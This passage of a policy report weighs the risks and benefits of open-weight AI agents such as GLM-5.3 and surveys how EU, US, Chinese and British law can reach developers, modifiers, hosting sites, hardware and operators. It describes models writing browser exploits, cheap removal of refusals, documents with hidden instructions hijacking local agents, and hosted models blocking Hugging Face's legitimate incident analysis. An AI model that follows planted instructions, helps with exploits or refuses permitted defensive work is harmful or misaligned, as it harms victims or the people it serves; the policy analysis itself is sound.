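A criminal who uses an agent might have committed the same crime without it. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, therefore ask about marginal risk, the risk that open models add beyond that of existing tools, such as search engines or hosted models. They propose six steps for assessing it, which the table below applies to the Firefox attacks.

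| Question | Answer for the Firefox attacks |
|---|---|
| What is the threat? | A criminal uses GLM-5.3 to steal files from people whose browsers haven't yet received a fix |
| How large was the risk before? | Such attacks were possible, but took a lot of time and expertise or special access to a hosted model |
| What defences already existed? | Weekly updates and layers of protection inside the browser |
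| What does the open model add? | Working exploits for all six releases tested, at about $1,000 each |
| How easily can defenders respond? | Fairly easily, if the developer can get fixes to users faster |
| What is still uncertain? | How many criminals could set this up, and how many victims they could reach |

The $1,000 covers only the computing for each attack after the setup was done. Epoch AI spent over $100,000 in total on its Firefox research, including early tests and a realistic practice environment. A criminal might spend much less, but would still have to do some of that work and then get people to visit the web page that carries the attack.

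How much risk GLM-5.3 adds depends on what a person could use instead. It adds a lot for someone with little expertise and no other AI, but much less for someone who could use the same model on Z.ai's servers, because no provider blocked these attacks. An uncensored copy would have added almost nothing, since the ordinary model never refused. The Firefox tests are therefore strong evidence that capable public models are a concern, but very weak evidence for worrying about the removal of refusals.

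Marginal risk also has a weakness as a rule for deciding what to release. Özcan and colleagues describe how OpenAI trained a version of gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks before publishing the weights in 2025. OpenAI released the model after concluding that it was not "substantially" more dangerous than others already available. They object that the baseline for this comparison changes as new models are released. If every release adds 10% to what the previous ones made possible, ten releases multiply the total by about 2.6, even though none looks much worse than the last. A developer could reduce this problem by also comparing each new model with what was available on a fixed date.

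GLM-5.3 has already been released, so neither comparison can inform that decision. The results can still help defenders set priorities and help developers decide whether to release the next model.

### The case for private agents

One benefit of open-weight models is privacy. A law firm, like the hospital with its patient records, doesn't have to send confidential files to another company. AISI also points out that a provider can't change or withdraw a model that someone runs privately. A business that has spent months checking how well a model handles its contracts can keep using that exact model. It also wouldn't lose access during an outage like the 18-day one.

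The stakes can be much higher for political activists. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* (Journal of Democracy, 2026), Gladstein imagines a dissident alone at night, using AI to plan the next day's protest. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her questions, and a government could obtain them through a legal request, a spy or a dishonest employee. Many people under authoritarian governments also lack the credit card that hosted services normally require, but anyone who can reach a site like Hugging Face can download a model.

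Gladstein works with the Human Rights Foundation, which has helped dozens of activists use AI assistants. Activists have used agents to build online museums about political prisoners, apps for the families of jailed dissidents and ways to communicate when the internet is down. These are also examples of amplification, and an agent that lets one criminal do more could do the same for a campaigner who has no staff.

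The essay goes too far when it describes the dissident as running a local assistant "with no fear of any information being leaked". An agent like OpenClaw keeps its memory in readable files, so police who seize an unlocked laptop might find the plans and the names of everyone involved. A security service could also send her a document with hidden instructions, which small models are especially likely to follow. Running the model locally does protect her from a government that demands records from an AI company, and for some people that is the main danger. Gladstein acknowledges that local AI is still early, and that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the agents activists need.

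Security teams have a more immediate use for local models. After hosted models blocked Hugging Face's analysis of the July break-in, the company switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the model helped the company reconstruct what had happened, identify the affected login details and separate real damage from decoys within hours instead of the usual days. The company complained that "the attacker was bound by no usage policy", as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported.

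Providers could reduce this problem by approving trusted defenders in advance, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. But a company that hasn't applied before an attack may not have time to apply during it.

Safety researchers also need open weights, because some experiments require looking inside a model or changing it. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek's R1 let independent researchers study a model close to the best available. AISI's Model Transparency team depends on open weights for some of its work. Even Anthropic's case against GLM-5.3 relied partly on an altered copy that its researchers could make only because Z.ai had published the weights.

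These benefits don't all depend on the same properties:

| Use | Does it need a model outside a provider's control? | Does it need an uncensored model? |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising patient records | Often, for privacy | No |
| Planning a protest under a repressive government | Yes | Rarely |
| Analysing a cyberattack | Sometimes, if hosted models block the work | Not in Hugging Face's case |
| Studying how safeguards fail | Yes, for many experiments | Sometimes |
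| Writing violent fiction | No | Sometimes |

Most of the case for private agents therefore supports open weights, not uncensored models. Keeping the benefits while avoiding the harm is still hard, because open-weight models are so easily uncensored. But if a developer found a way to make refusals last, hospitals, activists and security teams would lose little of what they need.

The balance of harm and benefit probably differs for each ability. Defenders need much the same hacking skills as attackers, and they can fix the flaws they find. Few people outside specialist laboratories have a lawful need for a private agent that gives detailed help with dangerous pathogens, and the possible harm is far larger and harder to reverse. Someone could reasonably oppose publishing a model with that knowledge and still support most open-weight releases. Interconnects similarly argues that fears about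 open models should stay specific, and that a country that banned open models in general would lose its influence over a technology that others would keep building.

### Power and self-interest

Some people defend open weights mainly because they distrust the alternative, in which a few companies and the governments that regulate them decide who may use the best models and for what. The Stimson Center warns that export controls and limited releases could concentrate power this way. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, adds that safeguards must cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors as well as public releases.

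Open weights spread this power unevenly. An authoritarian government can download the same model as the dissident and run thousands of copies in a data centre, while she runs one slow copy on a laptop. She may still be better off than with no private model, but that doesn't mean she gains power relative to her government.

Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese, and wants the US government to make safer open-weight models a national priority. That would give hospitals and activists more choice, but it wouldn't stop anyone from using GLM-5.3.

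Companies that sell access to closed models would gain from restrictions on open-weight models, because free models of similar quality take away customers. Lawfare repeats a claim that leading AI labs or their allies lobby for a ban on them every three to five months. The claim comes from an anonymous source whom Axios described as close to the Trump administration, so it is weak evidence of how often anyone lobbies. Gladstein accuses the leading American AI companies of opposing models that would move power from corporations to the public.

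That interest is a reason to check the companies' claims, but it doesn't make them false. AISI and CAISI don't sell models, and both found that open-weight models were closing in on the best hosted ones at hacking.

The companies on the other side have interests too. Nvidia sells the processors that people use to run open-weight models. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, promoted a letter supporting open weights, which more than 150 companies signed, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM. Gladstein praises Huang for this and also credits him with Nvidia's acquisition of Hugging Face.

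One sign of a company's sincerity is its support for rules that would burden its own business. A closed-model company that wants limits only on public releases is asking the government to restrain its competitors. Its warnings would be more persuasive if it also accepted outside checks on the powerful models it keeps for its own use, as Toh's argument implies it should.

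## What laws and other measures can reach

Most AI regulation works through the company that provides a model. A local agent runs without such a company, so a law has to work through somebody else. That could be the developer who published the weights, whoever removed the refusals, the site that hosts the altered copy, the company that sells or rents out the hardware, the operator, or the people and businesses the agent deals with.

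### Developers

The developer is the easiest of these to find, and once it publishes the weights, no single company can keep the model out of circulation. The EU's AI Act has the most detailed rules for this stage. They apply to any company that makes a general-purpose model available in the EU as part of its business, even if the model is free or the company is based outside the EU. Uploading the weights to a public site counts as making the model available. The company must document the model for regulators, give information to businesses that build on it, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

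According to guidelines from the European Commission (2025), open-source developers don't have to prepare the documentation for regulators or other businesses, and those outside the EU don't need a representative there. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary. To qualify for the exemptions, a developer must let anyone use, change and share the model without paying. The licence can include reasonable safety terms but can't ban commercial use.

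The exemption doesn't cover models with "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft.

Some very capable open-weight models may fall below that threshold. A standard estimate of training compute is six operations per token for each active parameter. By that estimate, training a model with 40 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 7.2 × 10²⁴ operations, which is 28% below the threshold. If the model's licence is also open source, the developer has no duty under these rules to test whether the model can break into computers. The Commission can still place a model in the systemic-risk category because of its capabilities, but it must decide this model by model.

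The Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since 2 August 2026. Gao (2026) writes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that its AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, impose fines and order a model off the market. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

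The office is small for this job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). An order to withdraw an open-weight model would stop only official downloads, so the duties that apply before release matter most.

American law requires less of developers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the largest models to publish how they manage serious risks and to report critical safety incidents, but it doesn't prevent them from publishing weights. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, nearly 14 times what the model in the example needed. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has a similar aim and is due to take effect in January 2027. Zhang notes that governments have so far mostly enforced transparency and have not prescribed particular safeguards. They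 have acknowledged that restricting open releases would be among the strongest protections, but they have no clear procedure for doing so.

The US government reviews some models before release. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 in June 2026, and the White House described the order's tests to leading companies on 4 August. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) reports that the order gives the government access to certain models in the 30 days before release. Participation is voluntary, and the tests cover only closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also reports that open models are exempt.

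An American open-weight model could still face review later if its abilities increased sharply, according to Xinhua. The White House had not published the framework by mid-October (Conner, 2026, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*), so it is hard to say what would trigger a review.

The exemption is hard to justify on safety grounds, because testing before release matters more when the developer can't correct the model afterwards. A writer for Tech Policy Press calls a ban on open models "a terrible idea" but argues that their developers should still have to reduce foreseeable risks to an acceptable level.

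### Releasing a model in stages

Some developers already restrict releases voluntarily. In the two weeks before publishing GLM-5.3's weights, Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled settings. It also offered to scan open-source projects for flaws, and said its models had found more than 2,400, according to Axios.

This gave some defenders a head start of two weeks, less than half the 32 days that organisations typically took to repair known flaws in devices at the edge of their networks.

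In November, Z.ai and Concordia AI published general guidance on such decisions, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. It sorts models into three zones:

| Zone | Condition | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The risk is acceptable even if someone uncensors the model | Publish the weights |
| Yellow | The risk is tolerable only with extra measures | Release in stages, or only to approved users |
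| Red | The model crosses a limit for a danger such as biological weapons | Suspend the release |

The condition for the green zone is demanding because a developer can't count refusals as a safeguard when someone will soon remove them. It has to test what a skilled team could make the model do after modifying it. Tse and colleagues therefore recommend stricter capability limits for open-weight models than for hosted ones.

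The guidance sets no numerical limit for the overall risk. Developers have to weigh the model's abilities, the people who might misuse it and the settings where it might run against society's ability to cope with the harm. Two honest companies could reach opposite conclusions, and a company in a hurry could convince itself that the risk is acceptable. The same model may also be tolerable in a country with good defences but dangerous in one without them, and releasing it publicly makes it available in both at once.

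Developers can compromise by giving the weights only to approved users, but any one of those users can leak the file, and Meta's first Llama model did leak. Letting approved users run the model on the developer's servers is safer because they never receive the weights.

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) also argues that developers should open a model step by step as they gather evidence that it is safe. It points out that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. A voluntary delay by Z.ai therefore doesn't bind Moonshot AI or Amazon.

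### Modifiers and the one-third threshold

A person who alters someone else's model can become its provider under the AI Act and take on some of the developer's duties. According to European Commission guidelines, this happens only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Their rough test is whether the change took more than a third of the computing power used for the original training.

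Removing refusals takes far less than that. Suppose a modifier trains the model from the earlier example on another 10 million tokens, about as much text as a hundred novels.

| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 30 trillion | 7.2 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 10 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ |
| Modifier's training | 10 million | 2.4 × 10¹⁸ |

The modifier uses a millionth of the threshold amount of computation, and would use only a thousandth of the threshold with a thousand times as much data. If a modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the guidelines substitute a fixed threshold. The lowest is a third of 10²³ operations, almost 14,000 times what this modifier needs.

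The Commission chose computing power because a modifier who uses a lot of it will probably change what the model can do in ways the original developer couldn't foresee. Removing refusals takes little computing power and is something the developer can foresee, so it makes some sense to expect the developer to plan for it. But the person who deliberately removes the safeguards and shares the result then has no duties under these rules.

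The European Commission has room to change this. Its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* state that they are not legally binding, although they will guide enforcement. The one-third figure is "indicative", and an official could argue that uncensoring a dangerous model significantly changes its systemic risk.

A better rule might apply to anyone who knowingly publishes a copy of a high-risk model without its safeguards, however little computing they used. It should apply only to publication, because safety researchers need to make such copies to study them. Requiring knowledge would protect the hospital that accidentally weakened its model's refusals by training it on discharge letters. But people could still publish these copies under a false name or from another country.

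Developers can use licences to forbid harmful changes to their models, but somebody has to enforce the terms. Özcan and colleagues cite reports that people in China used Meta's models for military purposes although the licence prohibited it.

The EU has taken a narrower approach to sexual images. According to Gao, the AI Act has since 2 December 2026 banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or explicit material without the consent of the people shown. This ban is easier to justify than a general ban on uncensored models because the output it targets has no lawful use.

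### Hosting sites

Most people get altered models from a few websites. Tse and colleagues regard these sites as the natural place for access controls, such as identity checks, after a model is released. A few accounts supply most of the downloads, so a site could have a large effect by acting on those accounts.

Hugging Face lists thousands of uncensored language models, so it evidently doesn't ban them as a class. A site could require people to register before downloading the most capable ones, or remove models whose pages advertise them for crime. Private companies as well as governments can make a hosting site change its rules. In 2025 Civitai, a site for image models, banned models made to depict real people after pressure from payment companies.

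The law puts less pressure on these sites. The Commission's guidelines treat the person who uploads a model, not the site, as its provider. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a site has to deal with reports of illegal content, but an uncensored language model isn't illegal in itself. In the US, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects sites from most lawsuits over what their users post. Courts haven't settled whether this protection covers a model's weights.

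China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, wants model providers and open-source communities to agree on shared rules, tell users about the risks and state which uses they prohibit. But Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on an original model often don't carry over when somebody uploads an altered version. Technical methods can sometimes identify which model a copy came from, which would help a site apply the original's conditions, but whoever alters the model can defeat these methods if determined enough.

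A strict ban would push some models onto file-sharing networks and smaller sites, where determined users would still find them, though casual users might not. A ban would also make the models harder to study, because existing counts of them depend on a public site that lists them.

### Chips, servers and export controls

Large models need hardware that relatively few companies sell or rent. The US already restricts exports of advanced chips, though its policy keeps changing. In January 2026 it reopened a way for Nvidia to sell H200 chips to China while Congress considered limiting remote access to powerful chips, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026).

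These controls can slow a company that trains models on thousands of processors. They do little to stop an operator who needs six processors to run GLM-5.3, or a single desktop computer to run a smaller model. They also don't restrict sales within the US.

A server company can check who its customers are and keep records for the police. But a criminal's agent may use the same amount of computing as a hospital's, and the company can't tell them apart without inspecting private data. Identity checks would therefore help mainly after a crime, and an operator with a stolen identity or their own machine could get around them.

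The US has also tried to control models directly. In January 2025 it introduced a rule requiring a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but left out open-weight models, as the law firm Perkins Coie explains. By July 2026 the government wasn't enforcing that rule, according to Tech Policy Press.

A Commerce Department order went further and took two hosted Anthropic models offline in June 2026. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to them, and the company shut them down for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time. An essay in the Harvard Law Review discusses whether a company exports anything when somebody abroad sends a prompt and receives an answer. The government lifted the order when Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't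 Hold* (2026) argues that the order was hard to sustain while similar capabilities were available elsewhere.

A company could obey an order like that, but once a model's weights are published, nobody can cut off access to them. Khawam (2026), in the Lawfare article *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only "at the right chokepoints". The obvious ones are processors and unpublished weights.

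Controls before publication would have drawbacks. A writer for Just Security argues that developers would have to check the identity of everyone who wanted an open model, which would end open access while doing little about misuse at home. A later Just Security article warns that restricting American open-weight models would drive users worldwide to Chinese ones. There may also be a constitutional obstacle, because it is unclear whether model weights count as speech. Vagle (2026) makes this point in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* and wants any licensing system to include free-speech protections anyway.

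China's government may have more influence, since most of the strongest open-weight models come from Chinese companies. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft exempts technology already published in open-source releases or papers, and offers simpler licensing for open-source exports. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through websites and apps.

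The draft would therefore not affect the published copies of GLM-5.3. Its effect on the next model depends on whether officials count a first release as an export. If they do, they could delay or refuse the release before the weights become public, which no American measure can do to a Chinese company. But a government could use that power to protect its own industry or security while still allowing releases that endanger other countries.

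### Operators

Breaking into a computer is a crime whether a person or an agent types the commands. In the US, the main law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986. EU countries have comparable offences under a 2013 directive, and Britain has the Computer Misuse Act. An operator who uses an agent to attack a company can't escape these laws by blaming the model, but the police lack a way to identify the operator.

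Accidents are harder to prosecute, because most computer crimes require intent. If a hijacked household agent sends scam messages to everyone in the family's address book, the parent who runs it probably hasn't committed a crime. A victim could still sue for negligence and argue that a careful person wouldn't have given the agent so much access. Courts have had few chances to decide what reasonable care means for a personal agent, so official warnings about OpenClaw might become evidence of what a sensible operator should have known.

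Regulatory law mostly exempts private users. The AI Act's duties for people who use AI systems don't apply to purely personal, non-professional activity. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, has a similar exemption for personal and household activities. The family with the invoices would normally qualify for both exemptions.

The GDPR exemption is narrower than it sounds. In 2003 the EU's highest court ruled in *Lindqvist* that it didn't cover a woman who had published details about her colleagues on a website, because anyone could read them. By that reasoning, the exemption probably wouldn't cover an operator whose agent posted an attack on somebody like Scott Shambaugh, even if the agent was only a hobby.

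A government could ban people from having uncensored models. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill of February 2025 proposed a narrower ban, making it an offence to possess an AI tool designed to create child sexual abuse images. A ban on all uncensored models would also cover novelists and security researchers who use them. The police could rarely enforce it without searching people's computers, so it would probably serve mainly as an extra charge against people already caught for something else.

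### The people and systems an agent deals with

Some protections work without anyone knowing who runs the agent or what model it uses. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a transfer. In the earlier forged-letter example, that check could warn the parent that the account didn't belong to the water company. It would work equally well if a person had written the letter without AI.

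An employee who gets an urgent call from a manager asking for money can similarly hang up and call the manager back on a known number. Even an agent that imitates the manager's voice perfectly doesn't control that phone line. The check takes a few minutes and can fail if the attacker has also taken over the manager's phone.

The law can also speed up repairs to vulnerable software. Since September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers of connected products to report flaws within 24 hours if attackers are actively exploiting them. From December 2027, makers will also have to provide security updates for new products. The update requirement addresses manufacturers that stop fixing their firewalls, but it doesn't help when owners never install the fixes.

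When a crime requires materials, suppliers can check the buyer. EU law bars the general public from buying some chemicals used in homemade explosives and makes sellers report suspicious transactions within 24 hours. Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with known dangerous sequences. Many already do, but while the checks remain voluntary, a buyer can look for a company that doesn't check. Tse and colleagues give compulsory DNA checks as an example of how society can prepare for more capable models.

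Laws requiring agents to disclose that they are AI are less dependable. Since 2 August 2026, the AI Act has required providers to design chatbots and similar systems so that people know they are dealing with AI. Generated text, images and sound must also carry marks that a computer can detect, according to Gao. These rules help with products from companies that obey them, but an operator running an open-weight model can remove the marks or tell the agent to pose as a person.

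Websites could instead ask agents for a digital credential showing who is responsible for them, and limit what unidentified visitors may do. GitHub, for instance, might let an agent without a credential read code but not publish comments. This wouldn't require cooperation from criminals, but they could steal or rent somebody else's credential. It would also burden honest people who need anonymity, such as the dissident planning a protest, so sites should ask for credentials only where an anonymous agent could do serious damage.

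### Current proposals

US officials have discussed stronger measures against Chinese open-weight models, partly because American companies accuse Chinese ones of training on the outputs of American models. Lawfare has reported talk of making companies liable for hosting Chinese models, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table". Nvidia and many other technology companies have warned against broad restrictions.

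*Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that by mid-October the US government had not imposed a general ban on the models or put their Chinese developers on its trade blacklist. The government was relying on narrower measures, such as bans on government purchases. These may protect government data, but they don't stop an American from downloading GLM-5.3.

Britain has no law aimed at open weights. Özcan and colleagues expected an AI bill in 2025, but the government now wants international principles first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). On 30 November the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, independent checks and disclosure of risks and incidents. Human oversight is relevant to agents, but a private operator wouldn't be a party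 to the agreement.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Treatment of open weights | Covers agents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose models | In force | Partial exemption, except for systemic risk | Only through the model |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Same duties as for closed models | Only through the model |
| US review before release | Voluntary | Exempts American open-weight models | Only through the model |
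| US sanctions or liability for hosting Chinese models | Under discussion | Directly targeted | No |
| China's export controls | Draft | Exempts what is already public; simpler licences | Yes, some agent technology |
| Britain's "Manchester Compact" | Proposal | No specific rule | Indirectly, through human oversight |

Most of these measures focus on the model, although much of what an agent can do depends on its harness, tools and memory. A rule for the developers of a harness such as OpenClaw would meet much the same obstacles as a rule for published weights, because OpenClaw is free software that anyone can copy and change. The rule could still improve the default settings, which would protect ordinary operators from accidents.

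### An anonymous hobbyist

Suppose a hobbyist removes the refusals from an open-weight model, packages it with a harness and some skills, and uploads everything for free under a false name. The download page describes it as an assistant for novelists and people tired of being lectured. A stranger downloads it, uses it to break into a medical practice's computers, and demands money for the patient records.

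In the EU, the hobbyist probably has no duties under the AI Act. Sharing the agent for free as a hobby isn't a commercial activity, and the modification falls far below the one-third threshold. Charging a subscription would make it commercial, and the hobbyist might then have to make the agent disclose that it is an AI. That disclosure wouldn't have prevented the break-in.

Criminal law depends on what the hobbyist intended. The EU's 2013 directive covers distributing hacking tools only if the tool's main purpose is crime and the distributor intends somebody to use it that way. A general assistant for novelists doesn't fit that description. If the page had promised help with ransomware, a prosecutor would have a much better case. British law reaches further, because it can be enough that the supplier believed someone was likely to use the program for a computer crime.

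American law generally holds people responsible for helping with a crime only if they meant to help. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided a terrorist attack by providing services that anyone, including terrorists, could use. The hobbyist could make a similar argument, though a court might distinguish an ordinary service from a model whose safeguards somebody deliberately removed.

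The practice could also sue the hobbyist for negligence in an American state court. It would have to show that the hobbyist owed it a duty of care and that the harm was foreseeable. The hobbyist would reply that the stranger chose to commit the crime. In the EU, new product liability rules treat software as a product from 9 December 2026, but they exclude free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity.

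| Who | In the EU | In the US |
|---|---|---|
| The stranger | Guilty of illegal access and extortion | Guilty under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act |
| The hobbyist | Probably not liable without criminal intent | Probably not guilty without intent; a negligence claim is possible |
| The hosting site | Must deal with reports of illegal content | Section 230 may protect it |
| The original developer | Had to assess the risk if the model was in the systemic-risk category | May have had to publish its safety practices |
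| The medical practice | Must normally report the data breach within 72 hours | Must tell patients within 60 days |

Although the medical practice is the victim, it has the clearest duties and is the easiest to find. Those duties are still useful because patients need to know that somebody has their records. They also give a small practice a legal reason to fix its systems before an attack.

Investigators would start looking for the hobbyist in the hosting site's account records, but those might not identify someone who used a throwaway email address and hid their location. The stranger is probably easier to trace, because they also have to break in, send a demand and collect the money.
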